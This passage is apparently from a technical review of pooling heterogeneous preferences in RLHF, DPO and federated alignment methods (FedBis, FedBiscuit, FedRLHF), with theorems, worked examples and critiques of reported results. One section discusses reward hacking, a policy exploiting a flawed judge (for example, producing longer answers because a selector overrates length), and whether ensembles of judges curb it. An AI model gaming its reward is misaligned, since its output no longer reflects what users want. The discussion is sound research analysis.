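A pooled reward can rank some answers wrongly even when the majority prefers the answer with the higher average utility in every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct such a case and also prove that no algorithm given only anonymous comparisons can always recover the order of average utilities. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends that impossibility result to any model in which choice probabilities vary continuously with scores. The hundred clients show why the result holds. If all of them had leaned towards A by the same 0.12, A would also have won 53.1% of the pooled choices. The average score would then favour A, whereas in the original population it favours B, and the two populations cannot be distinguished from the pooled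 data.

DPO trains no separate reward model, but Shirali and colleagues show that its implicit reward ranks answers by the same count. They give an example with summaries of three lengths and three equally common types of reader. The first type scores the long summary 4, the medium 1 and the short 0. The second type reverses these scores. The third scores the medium summary 1 and the others 0. On average, the long and short summaries each score 1.33 and the medium one scores 1. But the medium summary beats each of the others in 50.3% of comparisons, so pooled training ranks it first even though no type of reader strongly likes it.

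A lead of that size produces only a tiny reward difference, so a reasonable KL penalty would leave the policy close to where it began. That is a poor outcome when two thirds of the readers had strong opinions.

The Borda count also depends on which answers people compared. In another example, two equally common types of user judge three answers, whose average scores are 4.5, 5 and 4. The first two answers appear equally often in the data. DPO correctly prefers the second answer when the third makes up 2% of the sampled answers, but prefers the first when the third makes up 4%. More data would not help, since the result assumes an infinite amount. Noise can also change the result. With the three answers sampled evenly, DPO prefers the first, but it switches to the second if all users choose less consistently.

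To see how often this happens with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues estimated scores for each answer option in 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. In 306 of them (20%), changing how often the options were sampled could alter the Borda ranking, and in 136 it could change the top option. For half of the affected questions, a moderate shift of less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough. Survey options are not chatbot replies, and the scores come from a fitted model, so the 20% is only a rough guide, but it does show that the effect can occur without contrived numbers.

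Federated systems are especially prone to this problem. In ordinary RLHF, one team decides which answers raters compare, but in a federated system the pairs come from whatever answers each client's users saw. Those answers may come from different versions of the assistant, and the mix of pairs changes with the clients that join each round.

The best evidence from human labels compares two instructions to raters, not two populations. In a public dataset from Anthropic, raters judged some pairs of replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each set and a third on both. They then tested the models on pairs containing one safe and one harmful reply to a jailbreak prompt. The harmlessness model scored the harmful reply higher in 3.7% of cases, the helpfulness model in 52.4%, and the combined model in 25.1%. The combined model had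 no information about which instruction a rater had followed, and its scores lost much of the caution that the harmlessness raters had expressed.

The proposed remedy is a model that predicts a distribution of scores for each answer. A wide distribution is a sign of hidden context. The answers themselves explained 0.53 of the variation in scores on the combined data, compared with 0.89 and 0.77 on the separate halves. Ranking answers by a pessimistic estimate from the bottom of the distribution cut the jailbreak figure to between 13% and 20%, with helpfulness accuracy about two points below the ordinary combined model's. But a wide distribution shows only that people disagree about an answer, not who disagrees or whose view should prevail.

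### The MaxMin-RLHF theorem

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, ask how much one particular group can lose. They call their main theorem an impossibility result for RLHF with a single reward. It starts from a bound on the reward model. Let $\phi^*$ be the parameters of the pooled reward, and $\phi_u^*$ the parameters that would fit group $u$ alone. Then

$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u^*\| \ge \frac{\epsilon\,\big(1-\eta(u)\big)}{4D}.$$

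Here $\eta(u)$ is group $u$'s share of the data, and $D$ is an upper bound on the size of the feature vectors that describe an answer. The term $\epsilon$ measures how unusual the group is compared with a reference group at the opposite end of the range. It is how much further $u$'s choice probabilities are from the reference group's than the next furthest group's are.

The theorem then turns this distance between rewards into a loss for the group. It compares the pooled policy with a policy trained for the group alone, scoring both by the group's own reward minus the KL penalty. The guaranteed loss grows as the group becomes more distinctive and as its share of the data shrinks. It falls with a stronger KL penalty, which keeps every policy close to the starting model. The group's share has a limited effect, because $1-\eta(u)$ only rises from 0.5 to 1 as that share falls from half the data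 to almost none.

The proof makes fairly strong assumptions. The reward must be linear in fixed features of bounded size, the data must be unlimited, and one group must stand out as the most distant. The proof also assumes that the pooled reward reproduces the pooled choice probabilities exactly, but Shirali and colleagues prove that a single Bradley–Terry model cannot do this in general. The bound can also be very loose. For the forty clients above, with features of +½ for A and −½ for B, it guarantees a mismatch of at least 0.26, while the true mismatch is 5.1.

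"Impossibility" is also a little misleading, because the shared policy is being compared with one tailored to a single group. No shared policy can match that standard for two groups that want opposite things, however its developers handle the rewards.

Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 play two groups of users with different preferences, trained a single reward model on both groups' choices, and varied the ratio of the groups in the training data. The table gives the share of test choices that the reward model predicted correctly.

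| Majority : minority | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the loss in accuracy for the smaller group occurs while the imbalance between the groups is still small. When the majority is twice as large, the reward model already predicts the smaller group's preferences slightly less accurately than a coin toss, while its accuracy for the majority has risen by only six points. These users are simulated, and real groups may differ less sharply.

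In a smaller test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated users wanted film reviews with a positive tone and didn't care about length. The other 20% wanted short reviews and didn't care about tone. A short, positive review would have satisfied everyone, but training on the single reward produced positive reviews that were too long. So a single reward can fail to satisfy a minority even when the groups' preferences are compatible.

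Chakraborty and colleagues respond by learning one reward model per group and repeatedly training the policy for whichever group is currently worst off. This maximises the minimum reward across groups, but preference comparisons don't set a zero point for each group's rewards, so the minimum depends on an arbitrary choice. Suppose one client scores A at 2 and B at 0, and another scores A at 0 and B at 5. The answers tie because the lowest score for each is 0. Adding a constant to all the second client's scores wouldn't affect any choice that client makes, but it can change which answer wins. Adding 10 makes A win, with a minimum of 2 against 0, while subtracting 10 makes B win, with −5 against −10.

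An average avoids this problem because adding a constant to one client's scores shifts the average for both answers equally. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, weighted averages (plus a constant) are the only way to combine clients' scores that gives the same ranking for every set of scores consistent with the clients' choices. To protect the worst-off client, a server therefore has to impose a common zero point on the scores before it can identify that client.

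### Three clients in a circle

Sometimes the majority has no consistent order for a reward to learn. Suppose three clients rank three replies as follows.

- Client 1 prefers A to B, and B to C.
- Client 2 prefers B to C, and C to A.
- Client 3 prefers C to A, and A to B.

Suppose two out of three clients prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A reward that agreed with all three majorities would need $r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)$, which is impossible. Each client's own preferences are consistent, so better labelling would not remove the cycle.

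If the clients compare all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward gives the three replies the same score. It predicts a 50% chance for each reply in a pair, although one is actually preferred 67% of the time, and training a policy on it doesn't favor any of the three. If the clients compare C with A less often than the other pairs, the reward ranks A first and C last. The fit matches the more common comparisons at the expense of the rarest one, so the ranking then depends on which replies the users happened to see together.

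Nash learning from human feedback, which Gölz and colleagues compare with RLHF, works directly from the win rates instead of learning a score. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats on average when a random user compares the two policies' answers. In the cycle, that policy gives each reply a third of the time, so each patient gets their favourite reply one time in three and has no way to ask for it.

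### How much satisfaction a method can lose

Borda counts and cycles show that a single reward can go wrong. Gölz and colleagues measure how badly with distortion, a quantity from voting theory. Distortion is the best average utility any permitted policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the policy that training produces, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means no utility is lost, and a distortion of 2 means users may get, on average, half the utility they could have had.

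Some loss is unavoidable. If each user supplies one comparison, then in the worst case no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}},$$

even with infinitely many users. This is 1.08 when $\kappa$ is 1 and 2.53 when $\kappa$ is 5. The proof hides a good answer among ordinary ones. With $\kappa = 5$, let 20% of users get a utility of 1 from one special answer and nothing from the others. The remaining 80% get nothing from the special answer and 0.1 from each of the rest. Every pair of answers then splits the users' choices almost exactly in half, so nobody can pick out the special answer from the comparisons. Yet its average utility is 0.20, against 0.08 for the others.

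Nash learning attains this limit, but RLHF does worse. Without a KL penalty, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of the limit, and when $\kappa$ is large it is at least roughly $\kappa$, which is about twice the limit. When the policy has to stay close to a reference model, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with $\kappa$. The analysis gives the same results for DPO.

In the exponential case, people have mostly compared two answers, A and B, with a popular third answer, C, and rarely with each other. No reward can match all three win rates, so the fitted reward is accurate for comparisons with C and poor for A against B. If the policy being trained can barely produce C, it has to choose between A and B, where the reward is wrong. This matters for federated training because clients' preference pairs may well come from a different model than the one being trained, and the server can't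 look at the pairs to check. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the outcome can get when the pairs come from the model being trained.

These are worst cases, and the one study with human ratings found much smaller losses. Brodkey and colleagues used scores that 3,369 people gave to four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person and measured distortion for six overlapping groups, defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise. The worst-off group had a distortion of 1.28 under an ordinary Nash policy for the whole population, 1.12 when coffees were served at random, and 1.08 under a policy that could respond to group membership. At least one group therefore did modestly worse under the ordinary Nash policy than it would have with random serving. The researchers chose the groups by judgement after seeing part of the data, and the experiment did not include a reward model.

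### What the client's identity adds

The impossibility results apply to anonymous choices, but a federated client can identify its own. Shirali and colleagues show that even with data recording only that the same person made two given choices, training can estimate how much score differences vary between people and correct the DPO loss for that variation. Every client with more than one preference pair has such data.

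The correction is an approximation that works best when disagreement is moderate. For the hundred clients, the average difference of −0.8 corresponds to a 31% chance of choosing A. The correction would raise this to 79%, well above the true figure of 53%.

An exact method exists if every type of user labels every pair. It keeps only the pairs on which all types agree, because the odds in those cases depend on the sum of the types' score differences. Suppose two equally common types have score differences of +2 and −5 between A and B. Both choose A 0.6% of the time and both choose B 11.8% of the time, and the logarithm of that ratio is −3, which is the sum. The method discards the other 88% of the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and reaches the right answer has to discard the disagreements. They tested the method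 on Llama-3-8B with three simulated tastes in length, and it raised the trained policy's agreement with the true average from 67.4% to 71.7%. But they resampled the labels until the types agreed, so the test gives little evidence of how much data the method needs.

The exact method would also require sending the same drafts to every clinic and comparing their choices, which would reveal much of what the clinics wanted to keep private. Shirali and colleagues suggest a less wasteful method, which trains a reward model for each type of user and averages the scores. This assumes that someone knows the types and that the scores are on the same scale.

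### When one reward is enough

Much of this theory concerns populations constructed to produce failures, and many preferences do not conflict. If every client prefers the same option in a pair, even by very different amounts, the local steps in the one-parameter example can't change the winner, because the settled value always lies between the lowest and highest of the clients' own optima, which all have the same sign. The majority's choice also wins under both the pooled reward and the average score when both sides' preferences are equally strong. In the earlier example, A would have won under both if the forty clients had preferred B by 2.

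Some disagreement is noise, and pooling works well despite it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled reward ranks answers by their true average utility if the hidden context adds random errors with the same distribution to every answer and that distribution meets mild conditions. Errors from tired or careless raters may come close to this. The disagreement in the Pell Grant example does not, because it concerns one particular kind of answer.

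Other disagreements disappear once the reward model has the missing facts. A patient who has just started taking tablets may want the explanation, while one who has taken them for years may want only the number. If the prompts included that history, they would differ, and one reward function could score both replies correctly. A client can supply such details during local training without sending them to anyone.

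A shared favourite answer also protects users from distortion. Brodkey and colleagues prove that, for their Nash-type policies, the distortion within a group approaches 1 when nearly all its members have the same favourite answer and the policy is free to give it. They do not prove this for a learned reward.

Pooling ignores how strongly people feel, which can be an advantage. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that giving extra weight to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. If scores were averaged, one client in a hundred could report a difference of −100 and shift the average by a full point, enough to overturn a clear majority. Under pooling with one local step per round, the same client can move the shared value by at most a hundredth of the learning rate each round.

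How far these reassurances apply depends on how much of the clients' disagreement reflects stable preferences. The disagreements with the majority that He and colleagues recorded could be stable preferences or lapses of attention. Telling them apart requires repeated choices by the same person, and in a federated system only the client can see those choices.

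## FedBis and FedBiscuit: a shared judge of answer pairs

Wu and colleagues keep those choices on each client, where it trains a judge on them. In their simpler method, FedBis, the server averages the clients' judges into one and uses it to label new answers. FedBiscuit groups the clients by preference, trains one judge per group, and has the judges vote.

### Choosing instead of scoring

An ordinary reward model scores one answer at a time. To train it on a preference pair, a client has to run the chosen and rejected answers through the model separately and keep the intermediate results of both runs in memory until it has compared the scores. Wu and colleagues consider this too demanding for users' devices. Their judge, a binary selector, is a language model that reads the prompt and both answers together and outputs "A" or "B". Each training example then needs only one run, although the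 input is longer. Wu and colleagues don't measure how much memory or time this saves.

A selector compares answers without scoring them, so the clients don't need a common zero point. It can also pick A over B, B over C and C over A, as the majority did in the three-client cycle. No scalar reward can represent such a cycle. The server's training of the policy can't preserve it either, because DPO gives every answer an implicit score.

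### FedBis

Each client enters every preference pair into its training data twice, once with the preferred answer first and once with it second. A selector that always outputs "A" is therefore right only half the time. The client then trains the selector to predict the position $i$ of the preferred answer by minimising the cross-entropy loss

$$F_m(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\phi(i \mid x, y_0, y_1)\big],$$

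where $\phi$ stands for the selector's parameters and $\pi_\phi$ is the probability it gives to that position. If the selector gives the right position 80%, the loss is 0.22. If it gives it 20%, the loss is 1.61.

The clients train the selector as a LoRA adapter, using FedAvg. In the experiments, the server samples five or ten clients in each of 500 rounds, and each sampled client takes 30 local steps. Wu and colleagues don't test whether the number of local steps changes the selector's choices, as it did for the hundred clients in the tablet example. To stop the server from inferring a client's preferences from its selector, they suggest secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the combined update.

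The server then generates $n$ answers to each of its own prompts, forms all $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and has the selector label each pair for DPO. As the paper describes it, the selector is given each pair in only one order. Training the selector on both orders discourages a bias towards the first answer but doesn't rule it out, so some labels may depend on the order.

### FedBiscuit

FedBiscuit trains $U$ selectors, where $U$ is an odd number so that a vote can't tie. The aim is for each client to have at least one selector that predicts its choices well:

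$$\min_{\phi_1,\dots,\phi_U}\; \sum_m p_m \min_u F_m(\phi_u),$$

where $p_m$ is client $m$'s weight and the numbers of clients assigned to any two selectors may differ by at most one.

Training starts with a warm-up, in which the server trains the selectors one after another for 50 rounds each, using the FedBis method. The selectors all start from the same language model, but each sees a different random sequence of clients, so they end up slightly different. The grouping relies on these differences.

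The server then sends every selector to every client. Each client tests the selectors on preference pairs it has held back from training and reports each selector's loss. The server assigns each client to the selector with the lowest loss, then evens out the group sizes. Suppose six of nine clients do best with the first selector, two with the second and one with the third. The server keeps three clients in the first group and moves the other three to selectors on which they had a higher loss. Each client trains only its assigned selector for the next 50 or 100 rounds, then the server groups the clients again.

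Wu and colleagues balance the groups because a selector with few clients would overfit to them, and one with no clients would vote without having been trained. But groups of clients with similar preferences needn't be the same size. If 80 of 100 clients share one taste, any group of 33 must include at least 13 of them.

Grouping also requires every client to be reachable at each regrouping, and sending three selectors to all 53 clients in the summarisation experiment increases the number of adapters the server sends by about 45%. Secure aggregation can't hide the clients' losses, because the server needs each client's figures separately. The losses therefore reveal which clients have similar tastes, even though the server never receives a preference pair.

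FedBiscuit also changes the averaging rule, because the number of sampled clients in a group varies from round to round. If $\mathcal{A}_u$ is the set of sampled clients in group $u$, the new selector is

$$\phi_{u,r+1} = \Big(1-\sum_{m\in\mathcal{A}_u} p_m\Big)\phi_{u,r} + \sum_{m\in\mathcal{A}_u} p_m\,\phi^{m}_{u,r}.$$

The weights now always sum to 1, but the steps become very small. With 53 equally weighted clients, two of them sampled from the group, the selector keeps 96% of its old parameters, whereas FedBis replaces its selector with the average of what the sampled clients return. Taken literally, the formula moves each of three selectors about as far in 350 rounds of grouped training as FedBis moves its selector in 11. The published algorithm also lists a server learning rate that the formula doesn't use, so the code may compensate for this. If it doesn't, part of any difference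 between the two methods comes from the step size rather than the grouping.

Once trained, each selector picks an answer from every generated pair, and the majority decides the label. DPO receives the same label whether the vote is two to one or unanimous. If a third of the clinics prefer long explanations and make up one of the three groups, their selector can learn this preference accurately and still be outvoted whenever the other two agree on the other answer.

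An answer can also win a majority of groups without the support of a majority of clients. Suppose 99 clients form three groups of 33, and each selector follows its group's majority on a pair. An answer with 17 supporters in each of two groups wins the vote, even if the other 65 clients prefer the alternative. This can happen because the server groups clients by their average loss over many pairs, so the supporters of one answer may be spread across groups.

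### Reward hacking and a panel of judges

Reward hacking is the other reason for using several selectors. If a single selector overrates length, for example, DPO makes the answers longer whether or not clients prefer them that way. Wu and colleagues expect reward hacking to be harder with several selectors, because most of them have to favor an answer for it to be preferred.

The argument works if the selectors make different mistakes. If each one picks the wrong answer in 20% of pairs, independently of the others, a majority vote of three is wrong in 10% and a majority vote of five in 6%. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is still wrong in 20%. FedBiscuit's selectors share a base model, which makes shared mistakes likely. Wu and colleagues take the idea of a panel from earlier research on reward models, including a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, whose title says that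 such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking."

When clients are grouped by taste, a selector that picks a different answer from the other two may be wrong, or its clients may have different preferences. The vote overrules it in both cases. This helps if the selector is wrong, but if its clients' preferences differ, the vote removes the information that grouping was meant to preserve.

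The most direct evidence on hacking comes from Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Client Preference of LLM Fine-tuning in Federated Learning*, the first version of the same work. They had selectors pick the best of several generated summaries and tracked the quality of those picks over the training rounds. Quality rose and then fell for a centrally trained selector and for FedBis, while FedBiscuit's was still rising after 500 rounds. They describe the fall as reward hacking. But no policy is being trained against the selector in this test, so overfitting to the selector's training data would explain the fall at least as well. The published version omits this quality curve. A direct test of the hacking claim would keep training the policy against one selector and against a panel, and compare when its answers start to get worse.

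### A benchmark with little disagreement

Wu and colleagues built their benchmark from two public datasets. The first contains 92,858 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They divided these comparisons among 53 clients by labeller, so each client represents a real person. Clients have between one and 12,985 comparisons, and a client with only one can't both train a selector and hold data back to test it.

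The labellers, who are the only real individuals in the benchmark, are also a poor test of conflicting preferences because their employer wanted them to judge alike. Wu and colleagues point out that the labellers met from time to time to agree on their standards, and that preference heterogeneity is therefore "not critical" in this task.

The second dataset contains 260,814 pairs of answers to questions on Reddit, and votes determine which answer in each pair counts as preferred. Wu and colleagues divided it among 200 clients so that each holds questions from a different mix of 18 topic areas. No client represents a person, and the preferences are those of whichever Reddit users voted. Users interested in cooking may prefer different answers from users interested in physics, but a single selector could learn both standards because the topic is clear from the question. No question appears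 at two clients, so the dataset can't be used to test what happens when two clients disagree about the same pair.

### Results on summaries

For the summarisation test, Wu and colleagues trained two small open models, Gemma-2B and LLaMA-2-7B, as policies. Auto-J, a language model built to evaluate text, compared the policies' summaries of 6,553 posts with human-written ones. One baseline, which the paper calls FedAvg, trains each client's model to imitate the answers its labeller preferred. Another, FedDPO, runs DPO on each client and averages the resulting policies. The table gives the percentage of posts on which Auto-J preferred the policy's summary to the human-written one.

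| Training method | Gemma-2B | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 67.3 | 76.8 |
| FedAvg baseline | 28.7 | 28.2 |
| FedDPO | 49.0 | 77.0 |
| FedBis, Qwen selector (0.5B) | 86.7 | 89.6 |
| FedBiscuit, three Qwen selectors | 78.5 | 83.3 |
| FedBis, Gemma selector (2B) | 77.3 | 86.2 |
| FedBiscuit, three Gemma selectors | 83.8 | 91.3 |
| FedBis, LLaMA selector (7B) | 82.6 | 91.9 |
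| FedBiscuit, three LLaMA selectors | 81.9 | 90.8 |

Every version of FedBis and FedBiscuit improves on the starting model by at least five points. The evidence for grouping is much weaker. FedBiscuit with three selectors beats FedBis with both policies when the selectors are Gemma models, but loses with both when they are Qwen or LLaMA models. Five selectors do worse than three in all six comparisons. One possible reason is that the selectors share the 500 training rounds, which include the warm-up. Each of three selectors gets about a third as many client updates as the FedBis selector, and each of five gets about a fifth.

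The size of the selector doesn't explain the results either. The best Gemma-2B policy was trained with the smallest selector, and replacing that selector with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model lowered the FedBis result from 86.7% to 82.5%. Sampling error in these percentages is only about half a point, but the paper doesn't report how much the results vary across repeated training runs, so some of the differences between selectors may be due to chance.

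Wu and colleagues are wrong to write that all the baselines fell well below the starting model. FedDPO fell sharply with Gemma-2B, but with LLaMA-2-7B it won 5,047 comparisons to the starting model's 5,032. They explain the drop by saying that clients' preference pairs contain answers unlike the policy's own, while FedBis labels answers the policy generated. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by giving FedDPO pairs from the policy. If it is right, the comparison is also less relevant to the use they have in mind, in which a model on the user's phone generates both answers and the user picks one. FedDPO would then have suitable pairs too.

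Auto-J preferred Gemma-2B's summaries to the human ones two thirds of the time before any preference training, so a high score here is not strong evidence that a model has learned what the labellers wanted. Some of the later gain may come from finishing summaries within the experiment's 80-token limit. In a sample that Wu and colleagues print, the starting model and FedDPO both break off mid-sentence, while FedBis and FedBiscuit finish. Almost any client would prefer a finished summary. In the same sample, FedBiscuit's summary adds that a favour "brought a smile to the elderly man's face", which the post doesn't mention.

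The first version of the work measured agreement with labellers, using LLaMA-2-7B for both selector and policy. FedBis matched the labellers' choices in 70.4% of cases, FedBiscuit in 70.5%, and a selector trained on the pooled data in 73.1%. Yet FedBiscuit's policy did much better than FedBis's when judged by Auto-J, at 80.7% to 71.4%. Grouping had hardly changed how well the selectors predicted the labellers' choices, so better prediction doesn't explain the gap. In the published version, which uses a different starting model, FedBis is one point ahead with the same pair of selector and policy.

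### Results on question answering

For question answering, the policies replied to the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval 2.0, a public test, and GPT-4-turbo compared each reply with one from GPT-4. The win rates are length-controlled, which means they are statistically adjusted to reduce the advantage of longer replies. Wu and colleagues varied the server's prompts, using either a few thousand Reddit questions or about 44,600 prompts from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. The table shows the win rates, in per cent, for the two settings with the best results for FedBiscuit and FedBis, along with the baselines.

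| Training method | Gemma-2B | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 2.40 ± 0.16 | 4.80 ± 0.41 |
| FedDPO | 3.28 ± 0.23 | 4.98 ± 0.30 |
| FedBis, Reddit, four answers per prompt | 3.66 ± 0.25 | 5.08 ± 0.31 |
| FedBiscuit (three), same prompts | 4.14 ± 0.27 | 5.34 ± 0.32 |
| FedBiscuit (five), same prompts | 3.80 ± 0.27 | 4.81 ± 0.28 |
| FedBis, SafeRLHF | 4.58 ± 0.30 | 5.25 ± 0.32 |
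| FedBiscuit (three), SafeRLHF | 4.03 ± 0.28 | 5.63 ± 0.34 |
| FedBiscuit (five), SafeRLHF | 3.85 ± 0.27 | 5.42 ± 0.35 |

The gain over the starting model is clear with Gemma-2B. With LLaMA-2-7B, the best result is 0.83 points above the starting model's, and the errors on the two figures are 0.34 and 0.41, so the gain could be due to chance. FedBiscuit with five selectors and Reddit prompts scored 4.81%, below FedDPO's 4.98%, although Wu and colleagues state that their methods consistently beat the baselines.

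They also conclude that FedBiscuit is better for question answering, but across all their prompt settings, FedBiscuit with three selectors beat FedBis in three of six comparisons, and most of the differences are no larger than the errors. They recommend the SafeRLHF prompts as the most effective source, but there were about ten times as many of these as prompts from other sources, so quantity may have mattered more than content.

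In both experiments a language model judged the policies' answers, and no client compared them. Even a perfect AI judge would have measured only average quality by its own standard. Wu and colleagues would have needed results for each client or group, measured against its own choices, to find out whether FedBiscuit serves clients who disagree. In the first version of their paper, they acknowledge the lack of real clients as a limitation. They also note that a binary selector has to pick a winner even when two answers are about equally good, as He and colleagues' annotators judged a large share of their pairs to be.

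### Later comparisons

*Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the missing measurements. It builds a rival method on FedBiscuit's code and tests selectors on held-out choices from each client. One experiment used 34 of the real summary labellers. The others used 40 simulated clients in four groups, who disagreed about whether answers should be elementary or PhD-level, and humorous or serious. The table compares FedBiscuit with a single selector trained by FedAvg, which is essentially FedBis. It shows accuracy before and after each client trained the selector further on its own data, for 240 steps with the real labellers and 80 with the simulated clients.

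| Clients | FedBiscuit, before → after | Single selector, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Real labellers | 59.1% → 57.1% | 60.8% → 63.0% |
| Simulated, equal groups | 68.8% → 71.5% | 50.4% → 94.7% |
| Simulated, unequal groups | 78.5% → 80.8% | 55.6% → 93.8% |

FedBis and FedBiscuit don't include this local training, so the figures from before it was applied are a fairer test of the original designs. Grouping gave no advantage among the real labellers. It helped a great deal among the simulated clients, because a single selector can do little better than chance when clients give opposite answers to the same pair. FedBiscuit still scored well below the 92% that Kim and colleagues reached with separate, centrally trained models for the true groups. After local training, the single selector did better in every case.

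These figures come from one run. Kim and colleagues used four selectors, an even number, and their main description of FedBiscuit mentions no step to balance the groups. They tested each client's assigned selector and trained no policy, so they never used the vote. A vote would have helped little in their simulation with equal groups, because two groups want elementary answers and two want PhD-level ones. Four accurate selectors would tie on every pair that contrasts those levels.

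*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does test the final policy, by comparing it with the starting model. Half the clients had only helpfulness choices from Anthropic's dataset, and the other half had only harmlessness choices. With ten clients and a small Qwen model, FedBiscuit won 48.9% of comparisons on helpfulness and 75.1% on harmlessness, against 48.1% and 77.3% for FedDPO. The two methods remained close with up to 100 clients and with Gemma-2B, so FedDPO's poor result on Gemma summaries doesn't carry over to this task.

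Koo and colleagues then varied how many of the ten clients held helpfulness choices and how many held harmlessness choices. As the number with helpfulness choices rose from two to eight, FedBiscuit's helpfulness win rate rose from 44.2% to 51.2%, and its harmlessness win rate fell from 78.2% to 70.2%. The evidence is thin, since a model from the GPT-4 family judged at most 30 samples per evaluation and Koo and colleagues were promoting a competing method. But both rates moved steadily in the expected direction across all the splits. With ten clients in three balanced groups, two clients can form a majority in only one group, so the other two groups' selectors can outvote that group's selector on every pair.

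## FedRLHF: each client shapes its own reward

In FedBis and FedBiscuit, clients influence the policy only through judges that the server has averaged or combined by vote. *FedRLHF* (Fan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) has no shared judge. Each client scores answers by its own standard, trains a copy of the policy on those scores, and sends the server only the change in the policy's parameters. Clients therefore don't have to agree on a reward or share theirs with the server.

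### One round of training

Client $k$ scores an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ by adding two terms:

$$R_k(x,y) = R_k^0(x,y) + \lambda H_k(x,y).$$

The intrinsic reward $R_k^0$ comes from the task itself, for example a check of the final answer. The feedback $H_k$ is a bonus or penalty between $-H_{\max}$ and $H_{\max}$ that reflects the client's judgement. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the feedback counts.

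For the tablet question, the intrinsic reward could be 1 for a reply with the correct answer, 18 days, and 0 for any other. Suppose a clinic's doctors prefer short replies and rate them +1 and long ones −1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a correct short reply scores 1.5 and a correct long one scores 0.5, but a wrong short reply also scores 0.5. If $\lambda$ is any higher, the wrong short reply scores higher than the correct long one. Choosing $\lambda$ therefore means deciding how much correctness to trade for style, and the framework has no rule for making that choice.

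A round of training follows FedAvg, with reinforcement learning as the local training.

1. The server sends the current policy to all $K$ clients.
2. Each client generates answers with its copy, collects feedback on them and computes their rewards.
3. The client estimates the slope of its expected reward and moves its copy uphill by one step with learning rate $\eta$. It repeats this for $\tau$ local steps, generating new answers each time.
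4. The client sends back the total change in its parameters, and the server adds the average of these changes to the policy, with equal weight for every client.

In the next round, every client replaces its copy with the new shared policy.

As written, the algorithm requires human feedback on every batch of answers at every local step, so in practice each clinic again needs an automatic scorer. Fan and colleagues leave the choice of scorer open. Each client now has to define its own reward, often from very few preference pairs, instead of the server defining one for everyone.

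### What the shared policy maximises

Fan and colleagues aim to maximise the clients' average expected reward. If all the clients receive the same prompts, this means training one policy on the average of their rewards. More generally, Labbi, Mangold and colleagues (2025) state in *On Global Convergence Rates for Federated Softmax Policy Gradient under Heterogeneous Environments* that when clients differ only in their rewards, the federated problem reduces to an ordinary one with the averaged reward. The shared policy in FedRLHF is therefore trained towards a common reward, even though nobody computes it. A client with larger scores has more influence on that reward, and the cap $H_{\max}$ limits how far any client can shift it.

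Averaging trained policies doesn't always reach the target, however. Take the hundred clients from the earlier example, and let their score differences of +2 and −5 be differences in shaped reward. The policy has one parameter, $d$, and gives the short reply with probability $\sigma(d)$. For a client with score difference $\delta_k$, one local step is

$$d \leftarrow d + \eta\,\sigma(d)\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)\,\delta_k.$$

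Training starts at $d=0$ with a learning rate of 0.1 and no KL penalty. With one local step per round, the average step always points towards the long reply, because the average difference is −0.8, and the policy ends up giving the long reply almost every time. With a hundred local steps per round, it ends up giving the short reply about 53% of the time, and with a thousand, 66% of the time.

This happens because the factor $\sigma(d)(1-\sigma(d))$ shrinks as a copy's choice becomes more certain. After long local training, the forty clients' copies have moved only a little further than the sixty clients' copies, so the average is closer to a head count. When the server averaged reward models, extra local steps had the opposite effect, moving the result from counting choices towards adding up preference strengths.

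In conversations with several turns, two users may react differently to the same message, so the clients' environments can differ as well as their rewards. Labbi and colleagues prove that in such cases the best shared policy may have to choose at random, and that a policy that uses the history can do even better.

### The convergence theorem

Fan and colleagues prove a bound on how far training ends from the best shared policy. With $\eta = 1/(L\tau)$ and $T$ rounds,

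$$\mathbb{E}\big[J(\theta^*) - J(\theta_{\text{avg}})\big] \le \frac{L}{\mu T}\big(J(\theta^*)-J(\theta_0)\big) + \frac{G^2+\sigma^2}{2\mu K} + \frac{L}{\mu}\lambda H_{\max}.$$

Here $J$ is the clients' average expected reward, $\theta^*$ the best parameters, $\theta_0$ the starting parameters and $\theta_{\text{avg}}$ the average of the parameters over all rounds. $L$ limits how quickly the slope of $J$ can change, $G$ limits how steep $J$ can be, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the clients' slope estimates. The constant $\mu$ comes from an assumption about the shape of $J$.

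The first term halves when the number of rounds doubles. The second shrinks as more clients join, but extra rounds don't reduce it. The third grows with the weight on feedback, and adding rounds or clients doesn't reduce it.

The third term can be so large that the theorem holds even for a policy that has learned nothing from feedback. Suppose $L/\mu = 10$, $H_{\max} = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, and each answer is a single decision. The third term is then 1, but feedback can change an answer's reward by at most 0.1 in either direction. A policy that ignored feedback and maximised the intrinsic reward would therefore be at most 0.2 below the best policy. In general, its shortfall is at most $2\lambda H_{\max}$, which is no more than the third term whenever $L$ is at least twice $\mu$.

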